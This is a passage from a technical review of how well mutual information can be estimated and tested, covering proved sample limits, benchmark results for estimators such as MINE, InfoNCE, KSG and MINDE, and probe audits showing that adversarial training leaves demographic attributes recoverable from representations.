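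## Proved limits on measuring mutual information

Both the penalty and any check on its success rely on estimating mutual information (MI) from a limited number of pairs. Several theorems limit how good such an estimate can be, whatever network is the critic. The best-known ones concern large values of MI, so they matter little for a method that drives MI towards zero. The more serious problem is that samples alone can never show that MI is small.

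### A ceiling on guaranteed lower bounds

McAllester and Stratos (2020), in *Formal Limitations on the Measurement of Mutual Information*, proved a limit on lower bounds on MI computed from N sampled pairs. The limit applies to bounds that are distribution-free, meaning that their guarantee holds for any data distribution, and high-confidence, meaning that they are at or below the true MI in at least 99 per cent of samples. If N is at least 50, such a bound is at most 2 ln N + 5 nats in at least 96 per cent of samples, however large the true MI is. For 10,000 pairs, this ceiling is 23.4 nats.

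A simpler version of the theorem, for KL divergence, has a ceiling of ln N and a short proof. Suppose the method knows P exactly and sees N samples from Q. Let Q′ be a distribution that draws from Q with probability 1 − 1/N and from P with probability 1/N. The ratio P/Q′ is at most N, so D_KL(P ‖ Q′) is at most ln N. But N draws from Q′ have at least a one-in-four chance of containing no draw from P, in which case they are distributed exactly like N draws from Q. A method that often gave more than ln N on samples from Q would therefore also do so on many samples from Q′, where the answer would be wrong. If the method may be wrong on at most 1 per cent of samples, it can exceed ln N on at most 4 per cent of samples from Q.

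The Donsker–Varadhan bound has the same difficulty, because very high scores that occur less than once in N shuffled pairs can dominate its average of e^T without appearing in the sample. Belghazi and colleagues had claimed that MINE needs only a polynomial number of samples for a given accuracy. McAllester and Stratos found an error in the proof, which applied an inequality for bounded variables to e^T but used the range of T instead of the range of e^T. With the error corrected, the number of samples needed grows exponentially with the largest score the critic can give.

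*Wasserstein Dependency Measure for Representation Learning* (Ozair, Lynch and colleagues, 2019) restates the ln N ceiling for a method that has samples from both distributions. *Let's Measure Information Step-by-Step* (2025) extends the limit to measures that use divergences other than the KL divergence.

The theorem limits what a method can guarantee but does not cap the estimate it can produce. Foresti, Franzese and colleagues (2026) state in *Towards Diverse and Comprehensive Benchmarks for Mutual Information Estimation* that the estimate of any assumption-free estimator is at most ln N, but the theorem does not imply this. McAllester and Stratos propose an estimator that can exceed the ceiling. It fits models of the distributions and subtracts one estimated entropy from another, and the result is neither an upper nor a lower bound. Estimators of this kind suit large MI better than small.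 Song and Ermon found that the ones they tested did poorly when MI was low, which is the condition the penalty is meant to produce in a network.

### The variance of an ideal critic

Even a perfect critic gives a noisy estimate on a finite batch. Let r = P/Q be the true density ratio, and suppose that the critic has learned it exactly. Both NWJ and MINE then have to average r over n shuffled pairs. The true mean of r under Q is 1, and its variance is

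Var_Q[r] = E_Q[r²] − 1 = E_P[r] − 1 ≥ e^(E_P[ln r]) − 1 = e^MI − 1.

The second step holds because weighting Q by r gives P, and the inequality is Jensen's. Averaging over n independent pairs divides the variance by n, so Song and Ermon conclude that the variance of NWJ is at least (e^MI − 1)/n. For MINE, which takes the logarithm of the average, they prove the same bound only in the limit of large batches.

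Two balanced yes-or-no labels that agree 95 per cent of the time, like sex and diagnosis in the X-ray table, share 0.495 nats of mutual information. The lower bound on the variance is then about 0.64/n, so the standard deviation is at least 0.11 nats in a batch of 50, almost a quarter of the mutual information itself, and at least about 0.03 in a batch of 900. The exact variance of the average is slightly higher, at 0.81/n, because r is 1.9 for common combinations and 0.1 for rare ones, so it is always 0.9 away from its mean. At 10 nats, it would take about 1.7 million pairs to reach the noise level that 50 pairs give at 0.495 nats.

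The bound falls to zero as MI does. When z1 and z2 are independent, r is 1 for every pair, and an ideal critic's estimate has no noise. But a real critic lags behind the encoder. *A Reverse Jensen Inequality Result with Application to Mutual Information Estimation* (Wunder, Groß and colleagues, 2021) extends the bound for MINE to any critic by replacing the true MI with D_KL(G ‖ Q), where G is the distribution implied by the critic's scores. If the encoder has just made z1 and z2 independent, but the critic still gives the scores that were right when they agreed 95 per cent of the time, the true MI is zero, yet the variance is still at least about 0.64/n for large batches. The noise falls only after further critic steps have flattened the scores.

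### The ceiling on InfoNCE

InfoNCE avoids this noise, but its estimate cannot exceed ln K, because even perfect matching only identifies the right one of K candidates.

*Contrastive Predictive Coding Done Right for Mutual Information Estimation* proves a sharper ceiling, which also holds the estimate down when the true MI is well below ln K. In nats, InfoNCE cannot on average exceed

MI − ln( 1 + (e^MI − 1)/K ).

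If the true value is 2 bits, the estimate is at most 1.19 bits with 4 candidates and 1.93 bits with 64. The term (e^MI − 1)/K has the same form as the variance bound for NWJ. What appears as noise in one estimator therefore appears as a systematic underestimate in the other, and both are small when e^MI − 1 is much smaller than the batch. The following values come from the two formulas:

| True MI (nats) | Least standard deviation of NWJ, batch of 50 | Highest average InfoNCE estimate, batch of 50 | Batch needed to bring the NWJ bound down to 0.1 |
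|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.03 | 0.049 | 5 |
| 0.495 | 0.11 | 0.482 | 64 |
| 2 | 0.36 | 1.88 | 639 |
| 5 | 1.72 | 3.63 | about 15,000 |
| 10 | 21 | 3.91 | about 2.2 million |

A penalised network should end near the top of this table. It may start further down, because two subspaces computed from the same X-ray can both encode features such as body size or image contrast, and so share much more information than the two labels do. Early estimates may then be noisy or far too low, but even a low estimate can show a dependence that the encoder can reduce.

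*Contrastive Predictive Coding Done Right* also offers a way around the ceiling. It adds a class to the matching task for the case where none of the candidates is the true partner. This fixes the scale of the critic's scores, which InfoNCE leaves undetermined, so the MI can be computed directly from the learned density ratio. The resulting estimate is not a guaranteed lower bound, so McAllester and Stratos's limit does not apply to it.

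### Why samples cannot show that MI is small

To show that a penalty has worked, a designer needs a guaranteed upper limit on the true MI, and no such limit exists without assumptions about the distribution. A lower bound is not enough, because a bound of zero shows only that the true MI is at least zero, which is always the case.

Let z1 take one of 10¹² values with equal probability, and let a secret random permutation of those values determine z2. Each z1 has exactly one partner, so the MI is ln 10¹², or about 27.6 nats. In a sample of 10,000 (z1, z2) pairs, there are about 50 million ways to pick two of them, and any two share the same z1 with probability 10⁻¹², so the chance of any repeat is about 1 in 20,000. Without a repeat, the sample contains 10,000 different values of z1, each paired with a different, randomly chosen value of z2. Two independent variables would produce the same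 kind of data, except for equally rare repeats.

No critic or statistical test can use these data to distinguish the two cases. If a method classifies the MI as below 1 nat in 95 per cent of samples from independent variables, it will wrongly do the same in almost 95 per cent of samples where a permutation links the variables, averaged over the possible permutations. The permutation is detectable only when a value of z1 repeats, because it then always comes with the same z2. A sample needs about 1.2 million pairs to have an even chance of containing a repeat. McAllester and Stratos use the same birthday-paradox calculation to prove their theorem for MI.

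The same problem arises with a binary attribute. Suppose that a coin toss assigns each of the 10¹² values of z1 to either men or women. Anyone who knew the assignment could read a patient's sex from z1 without error, so the MI is about 0.69 nats, the maximum for a binary attribute. But in a sample of 10,000 patients with no repeated z1, sex would look like coin tosses unrelated to z1.

Pichler, Piantanida and Koliander (2020) show more generally, in *On the Estimation of Information Measures of Continuous Distributions*, that for any estimator, sample size and margin of error, there is a continuous distribution on which the estimator is almost always wrong by more than that margin. In their example for MI, X and Y are usually independent, but with a small probability ε, Y matches X or −X to within e^(−a). The MI is at least aε. With ε = 10⁻⁶, a sample of 10,000 pairs has about a 1 per cent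 chance of containing such a match, yet setting a to 10 million makes the MI at least 10 nats.

That copy would need millions of decimal places, which no network can store. The permutation needs much less precision, since 10¹² values take only about 40 bits, which fit in two ordinary 32-bit numbers. Even so, training does not obviously reward an encoder for building such a permutation, and a linear classifier could not exploit one. A more realistic risk is a milder scrambling that a small critic cannot detect but a larger classifier can learn to decode. The penalty does reward this, because the encoder is trained to lower the critic's estimate.

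Guarantees become possible when each variable has a known, finite set of possible values. *Confidence Intervals for the Mutual Information* (2013) constructs intervals for this case. *Testing (Conditional) Mutual Information* (Seyfried, Sen and Tomamichel, 2025) determines how many samples are needed to distinguish an MI of zero from an MI of at least ε. If both variables have d possible values and ε is below 1, the number grows as d/ε, apart from logarithmic factors. For ε = 0.01 nats, this is in the hundreds for two yes-or-no variables and about 10¹⁴ for variables with 10¹² values. A designer could round z1 and z2 to a few values each and test those. The result would cover only the rounded representation, but it would be useful if the final classifier received only the rounded values too.

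### Restricting the critic or adding noise

A restricted critic makes estimation easier by changing what is measured. A small network, or one with limits on its scores, measures only the dependence that it can express. Ozair and colleagues restrict the critic to 1-Lipschitz functions, whose output can change by no more than the distance between two inputs. They replace MI with

sup over 1-Lipschitz f of E_P[f] − E_Q[f],

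which is the Wasserstein distance between the true and the shuffled pairs. A KL divergence can be large because of minute differences between samples, whereas the Wasserstein distance takes account of how far apart they are.

If the 10¹² values are evenly spaced between 0 and 1, the pairs produced by the secret permutation fill the unit square almost uniformly. A Lipschitz critic gives nearly equal outputs for neighbouring points, so its measure of dependence is close to zero even though the MI is 27.6 nats. The small value is correct for what it measures, but it does not rule out information that a less restricted classifier could extract. Ozair and colleagues designed the measure for maximising dependence. As a penalty it has another weakness, because an encoder can reduce it just by shrinking all its outputs.

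Adding noise to the representation, by contrast, can remove the hidden information. In the permutation example, suppose both variables receive independent Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.01. A noisy z1 is then compatible with roughly 10¹⁰ original values, whose partners are scattered over the whole interval, so almost none of the dependence survives. In general, a single number with variance v can carry at most ½ ln(1 + v/σ²) nats about anything else once Gaussian noise with variance σ² is added to it. For values spread evenly between 0 and 1 and noise with a standard deviation of 0.01, this limit is 3.4 nats.

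Foresti and colleagues show that MI is very sensitive to noise when two variables are almost identical. In their example, two Gaussian variables with variance 1 and a correlation of 1 − 10⁻⁹ share about 10 nats. By the Gaussian formula, adding noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 to each reduces this to about 2 nats. They treat the loss as an error, because some estimators add noise to the data and so measure the MI of the noisy version. When a network is trained to reduce MI, the loss is useful, provided that the classifier also receives the noisy representation. If the noise is added only in the estimator, the clean z1 may still contain all the information that the noise hid.

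Adding Gaussian noise to a representation also helps to meet the conditions for a guarantee. Pichler and colleagues prove that confidence intervals exist for continuous variables if their range is known and their density is Lipschitz with a known constant. They also show that the guarantee is impossible without both conditions. The noise limits how steep the density can be, and the designer can work out that limit from the noise level. The range still has to be limited separately, because an encoder could make the same noise irrelevant by multiplying its outputs by 1,000.

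The intervals are wide in practice. Pichler and colleagues compute the MI from three entropy estimates, each with a random-error term of √((2/N) ln(2/δ)) × ln N at confidence 1 − δ. With the 21,892 X-rays and 95 per cent confidence for each entropy, this term is about 0.18 nats, or 0.55 nats for all three. That total exceeds the 0.495 nats that the labels share, and it leaves out the error from sorting the data into bins, which grows with each extra dimension. Pichler and colleagues call the result a proof of concept and acknowledge that the random-error term is loose.

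### Testing conditional independence is harder still

Some versions of the penalty target conditional mutual information, so a designer may want to test whether z1 and the nuisance attribute are independent given a third variable. For ordinary independence, a test can keep false alarms rare without assumptions. It shuffles the pairing many times, computes the test statistic for each shuffle, and reports dependence only if the statistic for the original data is extreme by comparison. Such a test may miss a hidden permutation, but it can detect many real dependences.

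Shah and Peters (2018), in *The Hardness of Conditional Independence Testing and the Generalised Covariance Measure*, proved a limit on testing whether X and Y are independent given a continuous variable Z. If a test's false-alarm rate is at most 5 per cent for every conditionally independent distribution with a density, then its chance of detecting dependence is also at most 5 per cent for every conditionally dependent distribution with a density. Such a test does no better than ignoring the data and raising an alarm at random in 5 per cent of cases.

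The proof works by encoding X in the later digits of Z. Suppose that z1 depends on the patient's sex even among patients of the same age. We can then change each recorded age only far beyond the decimal point, so that those digits encode z1 to high precision. The data look practically unchanged, but the exact age now determines z1, apart from a little added noise, so z1 no longer depends on sex once the age is known. A test that detected dependence in the original data would also report it in the altered data, where conditional independence holds. Shah and Peters also show that some dependent distributions are well separated from every individual conditionally independent one, so the difficulty is not simply that the two kinds always lie close together.

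The result does not apply when Z takes only a few values. To test independence given a yes-or-no diagnosis, a designer can test the patients with effusion and those without it separately. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) likewise states that testing is possible when Z is discrete, but that no test beats chance when every single value of Z has probability zero. Conditioning on age or a continuous severity score therefore needs further assumptions.

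Later work mostly looks for assumptions that are weak enough to be credible. Shah and Peters propose predicting X from Z and Y from Z, then testing whether the two sets of errors are correlated. The test's false-alarm rate is reliable for large samples if the predictions are accurate enough, but the test misses any dependence that leaves the errors uncorrelated. *On the Hardness of Conditional Independence Testing In Practice* (2025) considers kernel-based tests and notes that a valid and useful test is easy to build if certain conditional averages are known exactly. *Local permutation tests for conditional independence* (2026) reviews tests that assume the distributions of X and Y change smoothly with Z. *Testing conditional independence under isotonicity* (2025) instead restricts the shape of the distribution of X given Z, which avoids estimating it.

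One could object that this requirement on false alarms is too strict. Even the ordinary t-test for a mean of zero fails it, and no test of the mean could beat chance if its false-alarm rate had to hold uniformly over all distributions with finite variance. Statisticians accept the t-test because, for each fixed distribution, its false-alarm rate becomes correct as the sample grows. Sutherland (2026), in *Conditional Independence Is Not (Quite) Pointwise Testable*, asked whether conditional independence can be tested under this weaker requirement. Two earlier papers had claimed tests that would settle the question, but both proofs contained errors.

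Weakening the requirement only partly solves the problem. Sutherland proved that every test meeting the weaker requirement detects some dependent distributions barely more often than chance, however much data it gets. The t-test does not have this limitation. Under the weaker requirement, however, a test can beat chance against every dependent distribution. Sutherland constructs one with a threshold that the user chooses. Its detection rate tends to 100 per cent when a particular measure of dependence exceeds the threshold. With a false-alarm rate of 5 per cent, it detects dependence at half the threshold about 52 per cent of the time. Lowering the threshold towards zero as the data accumulate would eventually catch every dependence, but for some conditionally independent distribution the test would then raise false alarms at a rate that repeatedly comes close to 100 per cent.

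## Tests of the estimators on data with a known answer

The theorems describe worst cases. To measure the errors on less contrived data, researchers run the estimators on data whose mutual information (MI) they know in advance. The broadest of these tests, from 2025 and 2026, support using critic-based estimators such as MINE when the MI is low and the data are already compressed. They also show how quickly the estimates degrade when either condition fails.

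### Building data with a known MI

The simplest test data come from distributions with a formula for the MI, such as correlated Gaussian variables. If independent pairs are stacked into longer vectors, the MI of the vectors is the sum of the pairs' MIs. Gaussian tests are easy, however, because the MI depends only on correlations, so Foresti and colleagues include other distributions. In one, x is uniform between 0 and 1, and y is x plus a uniform error. If the error ranges from −½ to ½, the MI is exactly 0.5 nats.

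An invertible transformation then makes the mutual information harder to estimate without changing its true value. Replacing y by y³, for example, loses no information, since a cube root recovers y. Foresti and colleagues train networks that bend Gaussian data into half-moons, circles or an S-shaped sheet. Such a transformation leaves the log-ratio ln(P/Q) of each pair unchanged, so it can complicate each variable but cannot create a new kind of dependence. A good benchmark therefore also needs several starting distributions.

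Pairing images by class gives more realistic data. Suppose we draw a digit at random and then pick two different images of that digit from MNIST, a collection of small handwritten digits. The images share only the digit, so their MI is at most that of the labels, and equals it if each image shows unambiguously which digit it is. With ten equally common digits, the MI is ln 10, or about 2.30 nats. Weakening the link between the labels lowers the MI. If two yes-or-no labels agree 95 per cent of the time, like sex and effusion in the X-ray table, the paired images have an MI of 0.495 nats. Foresti and colleagues also rescale the brightness of paired images to correlated levels, which allows MI above 2.30 nats.

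In *Accurate Estimation of Mutual Information in High Dimensional Data*, Abdelaleem, Martini and Nemenman (2025) paired noisy photographs from CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes. Perfectly distinct classes would give 6.6 bits of mutual information, but the estimates levelled off at about 4. Abdelaleem et al. attribute the gap to classes that look alike. That is plausible, but the test cannot distinguish a real loss of information from an estimator error, so 6.6 bits is only an upper limit on the true value.

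### Estimators without a critic

The recent benchmarks compare critic-based estimators with two other families. One is nearest-neighbour estimators, which need no training. The best known is KSG, named after Kraskov, Stögbauer and Grassberger. For each pair (x, y), it finds the distance to the k-th closest pair, then counts how many points lie within that distance in x alone and in y alone. If x and y are strongly dependent, points that are close in x are mostly close in y too, so the counts stay small and the estimate is high. The related WKL method estimates three entropies from weighted neighbour distances and combines them.

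MINDE uses diffusion models, the technique behind many image generators. It adds Gaussian noise to the data in small steps and trains a network to learn the score, which is the gradient of the log-density of the noisy data. The conditional version, MINDE-C, learns the score of x twice, once with y given (s_c) and once without it (s_u). The estimate is

Î = ½ ∫ E‖ŝ_c − ŝ_u‖² dt,

where t measures how much noise has been added and the hats mark learned scores. MINDE-J models x and y jointly instead.

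The estimator's weakness near zero follows from this formula. If x and y are independent, the two true scores are identical and the integral should be zero. But each learned score has its own error, e_c or e_u, so the estimate becomes ½ ∫ E‖e_c − e_u‖² dt. An imperfect diffusion model therefore gives a positive estimate for independent variables unless the two errors match exactly.

### No estimator wins everywhere

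The table gives the size of the error, in nats, for a selection of the tests that Foresti and colleagues published in July 2026. A dash marks a run that took too long or became numerically unstable.

| Data | True MI | MINE | InfoNCE | KSG | MINDE-C | MINDE-J |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw MNIST, paired by class | 0.5 | 0.24 | – | – | 0.18 | – |
| Raw MNIST, paired by brightness | 5 | 2.30 | – | – | 0.93 | – |
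| CIFAR-10 embeddings, 16 numbers | 0 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.07 | 4.06 |
| CIFAR-10 embeddings, 16 numbers | 0.5 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.14 | 4.10 |
| CIFAR-10 embeddings, 512 numbers | 0.5 | 0.05 | 0.03 | – | – | – |
| Gaussian | 1 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.11 | 0.61 |
| Gaussian | 10 | 3.88 | 3.89 | 3.79 | 2.28 | 1.94 |
| S-shaped sheet | 1 | 0.27 | 0.56 | 0.26 | 0.24 | 0.10 |

On raw MNIST images, MINE's estimate was off by about half the true value of 0.5 nats, even with 50,000 pairs. The published figures give only the size of each error, but MINE is built on a lower bound, so errors this large are almost certainly underestimates. In the brightness test, its error grew from 0.08 nats at a true value of 1 to 2.30 at a true value of 5. NWJ did worse than MINE in both MNIST tests.

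MINE is more accurate when another network has already compressed the images. Foresti and colleagues trained a ResNet, a standard image network, to turn each CIFAR-10 photograph into a short vector, or embedding, and paired the embeddings by class. MINE's error was then at most 0.05 nats at every true value from 0 to 2.3 nats, with embeddings of either 16 or 512 numbers. Its critic no longer had to learn to recognise objects in pixels. Foresti and colleagues conclude that compressing data beforehand helps neural estimators too, although one might expect a neural critic to learn the compression itself.

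KSG was at least as accurate as MINE on the 16-number embeddings and needs far less computation, but its distance calculations took too long on the 512-number embeddings. MINDE-J was off by about 4 nats on independent embeddings but was the most accurate method on the S-shaped sheet when the true MI was 1 nat. WKL's error equalled the true MI at every level on the 16-number embeddings, as it would if it had returned zero each time. On the half-moons with a true MI of 1 nat, however, its error was 0.03 nats, compared with 0.12 for MINE.

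WKL correctly gave an estimate of exactly zero on independent embeddings, but it would also have given zero on completely dependent ones. An estimate of zero is therefore evidence that a penalty has worked only if the same estimator gives a positive value on similar data that is dependent.

The error also varies with the kind of dependence. At a true value of 3 nats, MINE was off by 0.05 on Gaussian data but by 1.00 on Foresti and colleagues' rare event channel. In that channel, both variables usually fall into one common region, which reveals little. The remaining pairs carry most of the information, and critics tend to miss them. A leak confined to a small group of patients might be hard to detect for the same reason, but the published tests of this channel start at 3 nats, so they do not cover small leaks.

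At high MI every method performed poorly, even on Gaussian data, where estimating the correlation would be enough to calculate the MI. Foresti and colleagues attribute part of the difficulty to the formula for the MI. An error Δρ in the correlation changes the MI by about ρΔρ/(1 − ρ²). An error of 0.001 therefore shifts the MI by about 0.0003 nats when the true MI is 0.05 nats, but by about 0.4 nats when it is 3 nats.

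Diffusion models do best when the MI is very large and data are plentiful. On 64-dimensional Gaussian data with 128 nats of MI and 100,000 samples, the diffusion estimator MINDE-C gave about 100 nats and MINE gave 9.5. With little data, diffusion models can be badly wrong. Given 100 samples of a four-dimensional Gaussian with 8 nats of MI, MINDE-C gave 360 nats and MINE 6.2.

### When a high-dimensional estimate can be trusted

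Abdelaleem and colleagues argue that a neural estimate can be reliable in high dimensions if the dependence between the two variables involves only a few underlying, or latent, dimensions, the critic is flexible enough to represent those dimensions, and the sample is large enough to cover them. The sample does not have to be large enough to cover the space in which the data are recorded.

Their main test starts with ten pairs of correlated Gaussian numbers that share 4 bits (2.77 nats) of information in total. Two fixed random networks expand each side into 500 numbers. With 256 samples, fewer than the number of dimensions, their procedure with InfoNCE gave 4.1 ± 0.2 bits. KSG gave between 1 and 2.8 bits on this task. Even with 16,384 samples, MINDE-C gave 131 bits and MINDE-J gave 412.

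They then kept the total at 4 bits but spread it over more latent dimensions. With 100 dimensions the estimate recovered only part of the information, and with 500 it remained far too low, even with about 100,000 samples. Each pair becomes harder to detect because the correlation within it falls from 0.65 with ten dimensions to 0.23 with 100 and 0.11 with 500.

The procedure adds three checks to an ordinary estimator:

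1. Hold back some test data and stop training the critic when the estimate on them peaks. The reported value is the estimate on the training data at that moment, because the test estimate tends to be too low.
2. Enlarge the critic's internal representation until the estimate stops rising.
3. Split the data into two parts, then three, and so on up to ten, and repeat the estimate on each part. If the average changes in a straight line with the number of parts, extrapolate to unlimited data. If the line is too curved, report that no reliable estimate is possible.

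The first check is needed because the training estimate rises above the true value without any visible sign. The third check catches estimates that still depend on the sample size. Neither catches errors that are the same at every sample size, and the published results contain several such errors.

With 16,384 samples instead of 256, the procedure gave 3.7 ± 0.1 bits on the main test, three error bars below the true value of 4 bits. Abdelaleem and colleagues also applied their splitting check to a competing estimator, GAN-DIME, which gave 3.51 ± 0.06 bits on the larger sample. They say that the check detects this bias, but the line was approximately straight, and only someone who already knows the true value can see the bias.

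On a standard suite of 40 synthetic datasets, most with a true MI between 0.2 and 1.7 nats, the procedure was usually accurate to within a few hundredths of a nat. But on a five-dimensional spiral with a true MI of 1.02 nats, a critic with 16 units per layer gave 0.64 ± 0.04, and this estimate passed the splitting check's published thresholds for reliability. Increasing the width to 256 units per layer exposed the error by giving a correct estimate of 1.04 ± 0.08, but the same thresholds marked that estimate as unreliable.

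Abdelaleem and colleagues regard modest underestimation as a minor problem, because in most sciences the worse mistake is to report a relationship that does not exist. When the estimate is used as a penalty, underestimation is the worse mistake, because a low estimate suggests that the encoder has removed information that is still there.

Abdelaleem and colleagues obtained better results on raw images than Foresti and colleagues. They paired rotated and rescaled MNIST digits with noisy ones and estimated 3.13 ± 0.12 bits from 16,384 pairs. The true value is about 3.32 bits, so the error was 0.13 nats, compared with 0.40 for MINE in Foresti and colleagues' test at the same true value. The critic may explain part of the difference. Abdelaleem and colleagues used InfoNCE with a separable critic, which processes each image once and compares images by a dot product. Foresti and colleagues used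 a critic that processes every combination of two images, which made InfoNCE too slow to run on raw MNIST. The images and training procedures also differed, so the comparison does not isolate the cause, but it suggests that the failure on raw images can be avoided.

### What the earlier tests had found

Before benchmarks with realistic images and known MI were common, Song and Ermon proposed three tests that do not require knowing the true MI. The estimate should be zero for independent variables, must not increase when a processed copy of a variable is added (data processing), and should double for two independent copies of the same problem (additivity).

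These tests, run in 2019, used images from MNIST and CIFAR-10, where x was an image and y its top few rows. In the data-processing test, the estimator received the same image twice, together with its top rows and a shorter strip of those rows. The additivity test used two unrelated images and the top rows of each. The generative method in the comparison fitted separate models to the joint distribution and to each variable.

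| Estimator | Independence | Data processing | Additivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| InfoNCE | Passed | Passed | Failed |
| SMILE | Passed | Passed | Failed |
| MINE | Passed | Failed on MNIST | Failed |
| Generative model | Failed | Failed on CIFAR-10 | Passed |

The critic-based methods passed the additivity test only when y contained very few rows. With more rows, doubling the problem hardly changed the estimate. An image shares a lot of information with a large part of itself, so this looks like the saturation that the theorems on lower bounds and InfoNCE predict. Song and Ermon concluded that critic-based methods do poorly when MI is high and generative methods do poorly when it is low, and that optimising such estimates may have little to do with optimising MI.

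Later tests with known answers largely confirm the division between high and low MI. MINDE, a newer generative method, also gives nonzero MI estimates for independent variables. The more pessimistic conclusion needs a qualification, because critics can be accurate to within a few hundredths of a nat on compressed data. WKL's result on the embeddings also shows that passing the independence test means little by itself.

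Song and Ermon also note that an estimator that is wrong by a constant factor would still be useful for optimisation. That is a sensible standard for an estimator used as a penalty, such as CLUB, since the designer can absorb the factor into λ. In 2020, Cheng and colleagues presented simulations on Gaussian data as evidence that CLUB estimates MI reliably. These data favoured CLUB, because the conditional it learned was also Gaussian and so had the right form.

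Even with the exact conditional, CLUB measures strong dependence poorly, but on weakly dependent Gaussian data it is off by a nearly constant factor of two, which adjusting λ can compensate for. Foresti and colleagues did not benchmark CLUB, so their results on images and embeddings don't show how accurate the learned version is when its Gaussian conditional has the wrong form.

### Low MI and compact representations

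These tests are most encouraging for low-dimensional data with low MI. A penalised network should operate under those conditions, because the encoder has already compressed the image and the penalty pushes the MI towards zero. Each subspace in Müller and Berens's networks has only two dimensions, and Foresti and colleagues ran most of their synthetic tests in one to three dimensions. Foresti and colleagues report that critic-based estimators stay accurate at low MI with as few as 500 samples, and that the size of the critic makes little difference on their simpler distributions.

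On compact data with low MI, MINE and InfoNCE are the most dependable of the methods that can also serve as a penalty. KSG is as accurate or more accurate on many of the low-dimensional tests, but it is hard to differentiate, so it suits checking a finished network better than training one. MINDE would require refitting a diffusion model each time the encoder changed.

Estimating MI for the penalty is harder than the benchmarks suggest, for two reasons. The first is that weak dependence takes more data to detect. In a simplified Gaussian model, Abdelaleem and colleagues derive a minimum sample size that grows roughly with the square of the number of latent dimensions and inversely with the MI. With ten latent dimensions, their formula gives about 190 samples at 0.1 nats and about 2,300 at 0.01 nats. These are the minimums for detecting any dependence, and an accurate estimate needs more.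 A dataset of 21,892 X-rays is well above both minimums, but a batch of 50 is well below them.

Second, the CIFAR-10 embeddings make the shared information unusually easy to detect. A lower bound could not have come within 0.05 nats of the maximum unless the classes were well separated. Training a penalised encoder pushes the other way, because the penalty falls whenever the shared information becomes harder for the critic to detect. When the true mutual information was 1 nat, MINE's error was 0.02 nats on plain Gaussian data and 0.27 nats after the data were bent into the S-shaped sheet, although the bending removed no information. An encoder that learned a similar transformation could lower its penalty by about a quarter of a nat and keep everything it had encoded.

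In every benchmark the data stay fixed while the critic trains, but an encoder trained with an MI penalty changes in response to the estimate. An estimator that scores well on fixed data may therefore not work as a penalty. In Cheng and colleagues' simulations, for example, the leave-one-out bound with a learned conditional estimated MI better than the earlier lower bounds did, but it mostly did worse than them as a penalty in domain adaptation.

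## Checks for information left behind after training

An MI estimate near zero does not prove that the subspaces are independent, because the encoder can lower the estimate without removing any information. To check, researchers freeze the encoder and train a new classifier, called a probe, to predict the nuisance attribute from the representation. Since 2018, probes have repeatedly recovered attributes that the adversary used in training could no longer detect.

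### How an encoder gets ahead of its critic

The critic can fall behind even if it gets several updates for each encoder update. Suppose that z1 has several entries that the diagnosis classifier ignores, and that the encoder stores sex along one direction among them. A linear critic detects this code by weighting the same direction. Suppose also that each encoder step turns the code 10 degrees away from the critic's direction, and each critic step turns the critic 2 degrees back. With four critic steps per encoder step, the angle between them grows by 2 degrees a round. After 45 rounds they are at right angles, the critic's scores no longer depend on sex, and the estimate is zero, but a newly trained probe could still predict sex from z1 without error. With five critic steps, the critic catches up in every round.

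The learning rates matter as much as the number of steps, because both affect how far the critic moves for each encoder update. Ragonesi and colleagues set the two rates separately. They gave MINE 80 updates per encoder update on coloured digits and 40 on faces, compared with four or five in MIMM-X, and found that more updates worked better. They also clipped the gradient that reaches the encoder from MINE, because MI has no upper limit and its gradient can overwhelm the task gradient. They consider the estimator not to be competing with the encoder, but the critic can still lag because, as they concede, training minimises over one network and maximises over the other.

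More training steps cannot help a critic that is too small to represent how the information is encoded. For example, if z1 encodes sex by whether two of its entries have the same sign, a linear critic may never detect it. A larger critic can represent this encoding but may need more steps to readjust after each encoder update, so it can lag further behind the encoder.

An adversary that predicts the attribute directly has the same weakness. Moyer, Gao and colleagues (2018), in *Invariant Representations without Adversarial Training*, show that the adversary's cross-entropy equals H(y2 | z), the remaining uncertainty about the attribute, only if the adversary is the best possible predictor. Any weaker adversary overestimates this uncertainty and so underestimates the MI.

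### What fresh probes recovered

The best-known audit is by Elazar and Goldberg (2018), in *Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes from Text Data*. They trained a network on 166,000 tweets to predict sentiment, while an adversary tried to predict the author's race, inferred from location and wording, from the same representation. They balanced the data so that sentiment and race were unrelated and a guess would be right half the time. After 50 passes through the data, the adversary's accuracy was 49.0 per cent, which looks like complete removal. A new classifier with the same architecture, trained on the frozen representations of the same tweets, reached 56.0 per cent. The other pairs of task and attribute gave similar results:

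| Main task | Attribute | Probe accuracy, no adversary (%) | Probe accuracy, with adversary (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment | Race | 64.5 | 56.0 |
| Does the tweet mention a user? | Race | 71.5 | 63.1 |
| Does the tweet mention a user? | Gender | 60.1 | 58.5 |
| Does the tweet mention a user? | Age | 59.4 | 57.3 |

On 166,000 tweets that had played no part in the adversarial training, the probe for race did better still, at 59.7 per cent.

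These leaks are small in nats. If a probe predicts a balanced yes-or-no attribute with accuracy a, the representation contains at least ln 2 + a ln a + (1 − a) ln(1 − a) nats about it. This lower bound is 0.007 nats at 56.0 per cent accuracy and 0.019 nats at 59.7 per cent. In Foresti and colleagues' benchmark, MINE was off by up to 0.05 nats even on easy image embeddings, so it could not reliably reveal such a leak. A probe can detect leaks this small because its accuracy on 10,000 test tweets has a standard error of half a percentage point.

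The probe had the same architecture as the adversary, so the gap cannot be explained by the adversary having too little capacity. Elazar and Goldberg tried several ways to close it. Enlarging the adversary from 300 hidden units to as many as 8,000 helped with gender and age but not with race. Weighting the adversary five times as heavily left the sentiment classifier at chance. Using five adversaries at once lowered the race probe's accuracy to 54.8 per cent, but with ten the network could not learn its main task. Restarting the adversary at intervals brought no further improvement. They do not list updating the adversary several times per encoder update, which would be the natural remedy if the adversary lags behind the encoder.

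Elazar and Goldberg ruled out another explanation, that the encoder had hidden race only in the tweets it was trained on, by showing that probes also recovered the attributes from held-out parts of the training data. Some of the leak seems to come from rare words. Tweets that nearly all of ten probes classified correctly contained rarer words than tweets on which the probes split evenly, and Elazar and Goldberg suggest that such words received too few updates during training. Rare cases caused similar problems for critics in Foresti and colleagues' rare event channel, where a few pairs carry most of the information.

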